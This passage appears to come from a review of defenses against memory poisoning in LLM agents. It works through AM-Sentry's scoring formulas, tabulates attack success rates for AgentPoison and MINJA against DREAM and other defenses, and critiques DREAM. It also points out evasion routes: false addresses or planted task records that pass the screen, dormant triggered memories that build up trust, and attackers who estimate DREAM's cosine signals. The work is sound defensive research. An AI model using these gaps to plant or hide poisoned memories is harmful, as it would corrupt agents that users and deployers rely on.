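AM-Sentry, from Torres and colleagues, screens an agent's memories twice, once before the agent saves them and again after it retrieves them. The middle of its three saving policies has a language model score each candidate from 0 to 1 on usefulness for future tasks, reliability, how traceable its source is, and how much its type resembles an instruction. Two formulas then decide:

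- value = 0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × reliability, which must be above 0.4
- risk = type × (1 − source), which must be below 0.6

Here are four memories that the model rates as essential but completely unreliable, so that each has a value of 0.6:

| Memory | Type | Source | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction from an untrusted email | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | Reject |
| Instruction from a client's email | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Save |
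| Work procedure from an untrusted email | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Save |
| Colleague's "new address" from an untrusted email | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | Save |

This policy could let through the false address, which is the example Torres and colleagues use to illustrate their own attack. It could also save a false record of a past task, the closest thing to a planted demonstration, if the model scores the record as a work procedure. The strictest policy should do better because it has a model judge directly whether a memory could change the agent's behavior, and a second model check whether the text has manipulated the first. The screen after retrieval discards irrelevant memories, untrusted commands, unverifiable claims and contradictions. Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry greatly reduced the success of their attack with little loss of usefulness, but every check by a language model adds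 time and cost.

Liu and colleagues compared several other defenses on agents that answer questions about medical records (eICU and MIMIC-III) and general knowledge (StrategyQA). A-MemGuard resembles RobustRAG in that it compares the reasoning each retrieved memory leads to and discards memories whose reasoning conflicts with the rest. DREAM, their own method, gradually lowers the retrieval scores of suspicious memories. The table shows attack success rates with GPT-5.4-mini, in the order eICU, MIMIC-III, StrategyQA.

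| Defense | AgentPoison | MINJA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 100% / 60% | 91% / 63% / 91% |
| Filter for improbable text | 100% / 18% / 40% | 70% / 59% / 59% |
| Language model as auditor | 100% / 38% / 22% | 73% / 65% / 0% |
| A-MemGuard | 65% / 12% / 7% | 14% / 0% / 69% |
| DREAM | 2% / 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% / 12% |

A-MemGuard's results vary widely, perhaps because comparing memories works only when most of the retrieved ones are benign. It also took about 380 seconds and 75,000 tokens to answer ten questions, compared with 178 seconds and 46,000 tokens for DREAM.

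DREAM's results are excellent, but the explanation for them is less convincing. The method adds random noise to each memory's vector and computes three signals, which Liu and colleagues call geometric stability, retrieval competitiveness and semantic coherence. The formulas for all three use only two cosines, one between the noisy vector and the original and one between the noisy vector and the average memory. Noise turns a long vector less than a short one, so the first cosine mostly reflects length, while the second reflects how central the memory is. DREAM may therefore work largely by detecting unusual vector lengths and central positions.

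In one test on eICU, attack success stayed below 4% with either the first or second signal alone but reached 77% with both together, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the signals complement each other. DREAM also flags any memory that scores more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it will flag about a fifth of all memories in every round, even when none is poisoned.

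DREAM protects useful memories by raising the trust it assigns to those retrieved for successful tasks. This is a loose version of the influence limiter. The limiter rewards a rater only for improving a prediction, whereas DREAM divides credit for a success among the retrieved memories by retrieval score, whether or not they helped. A poisoned memory that does nothing until a trigger appears could therefore build up trust before then.

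Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how DREAM works could design memories to pass its checks, but they consider this difficult in practice and didn't test it. An attacker with a copy of the encoder and a rough idea of what else is in memory could estimate both cosine similarities before planting any memories.
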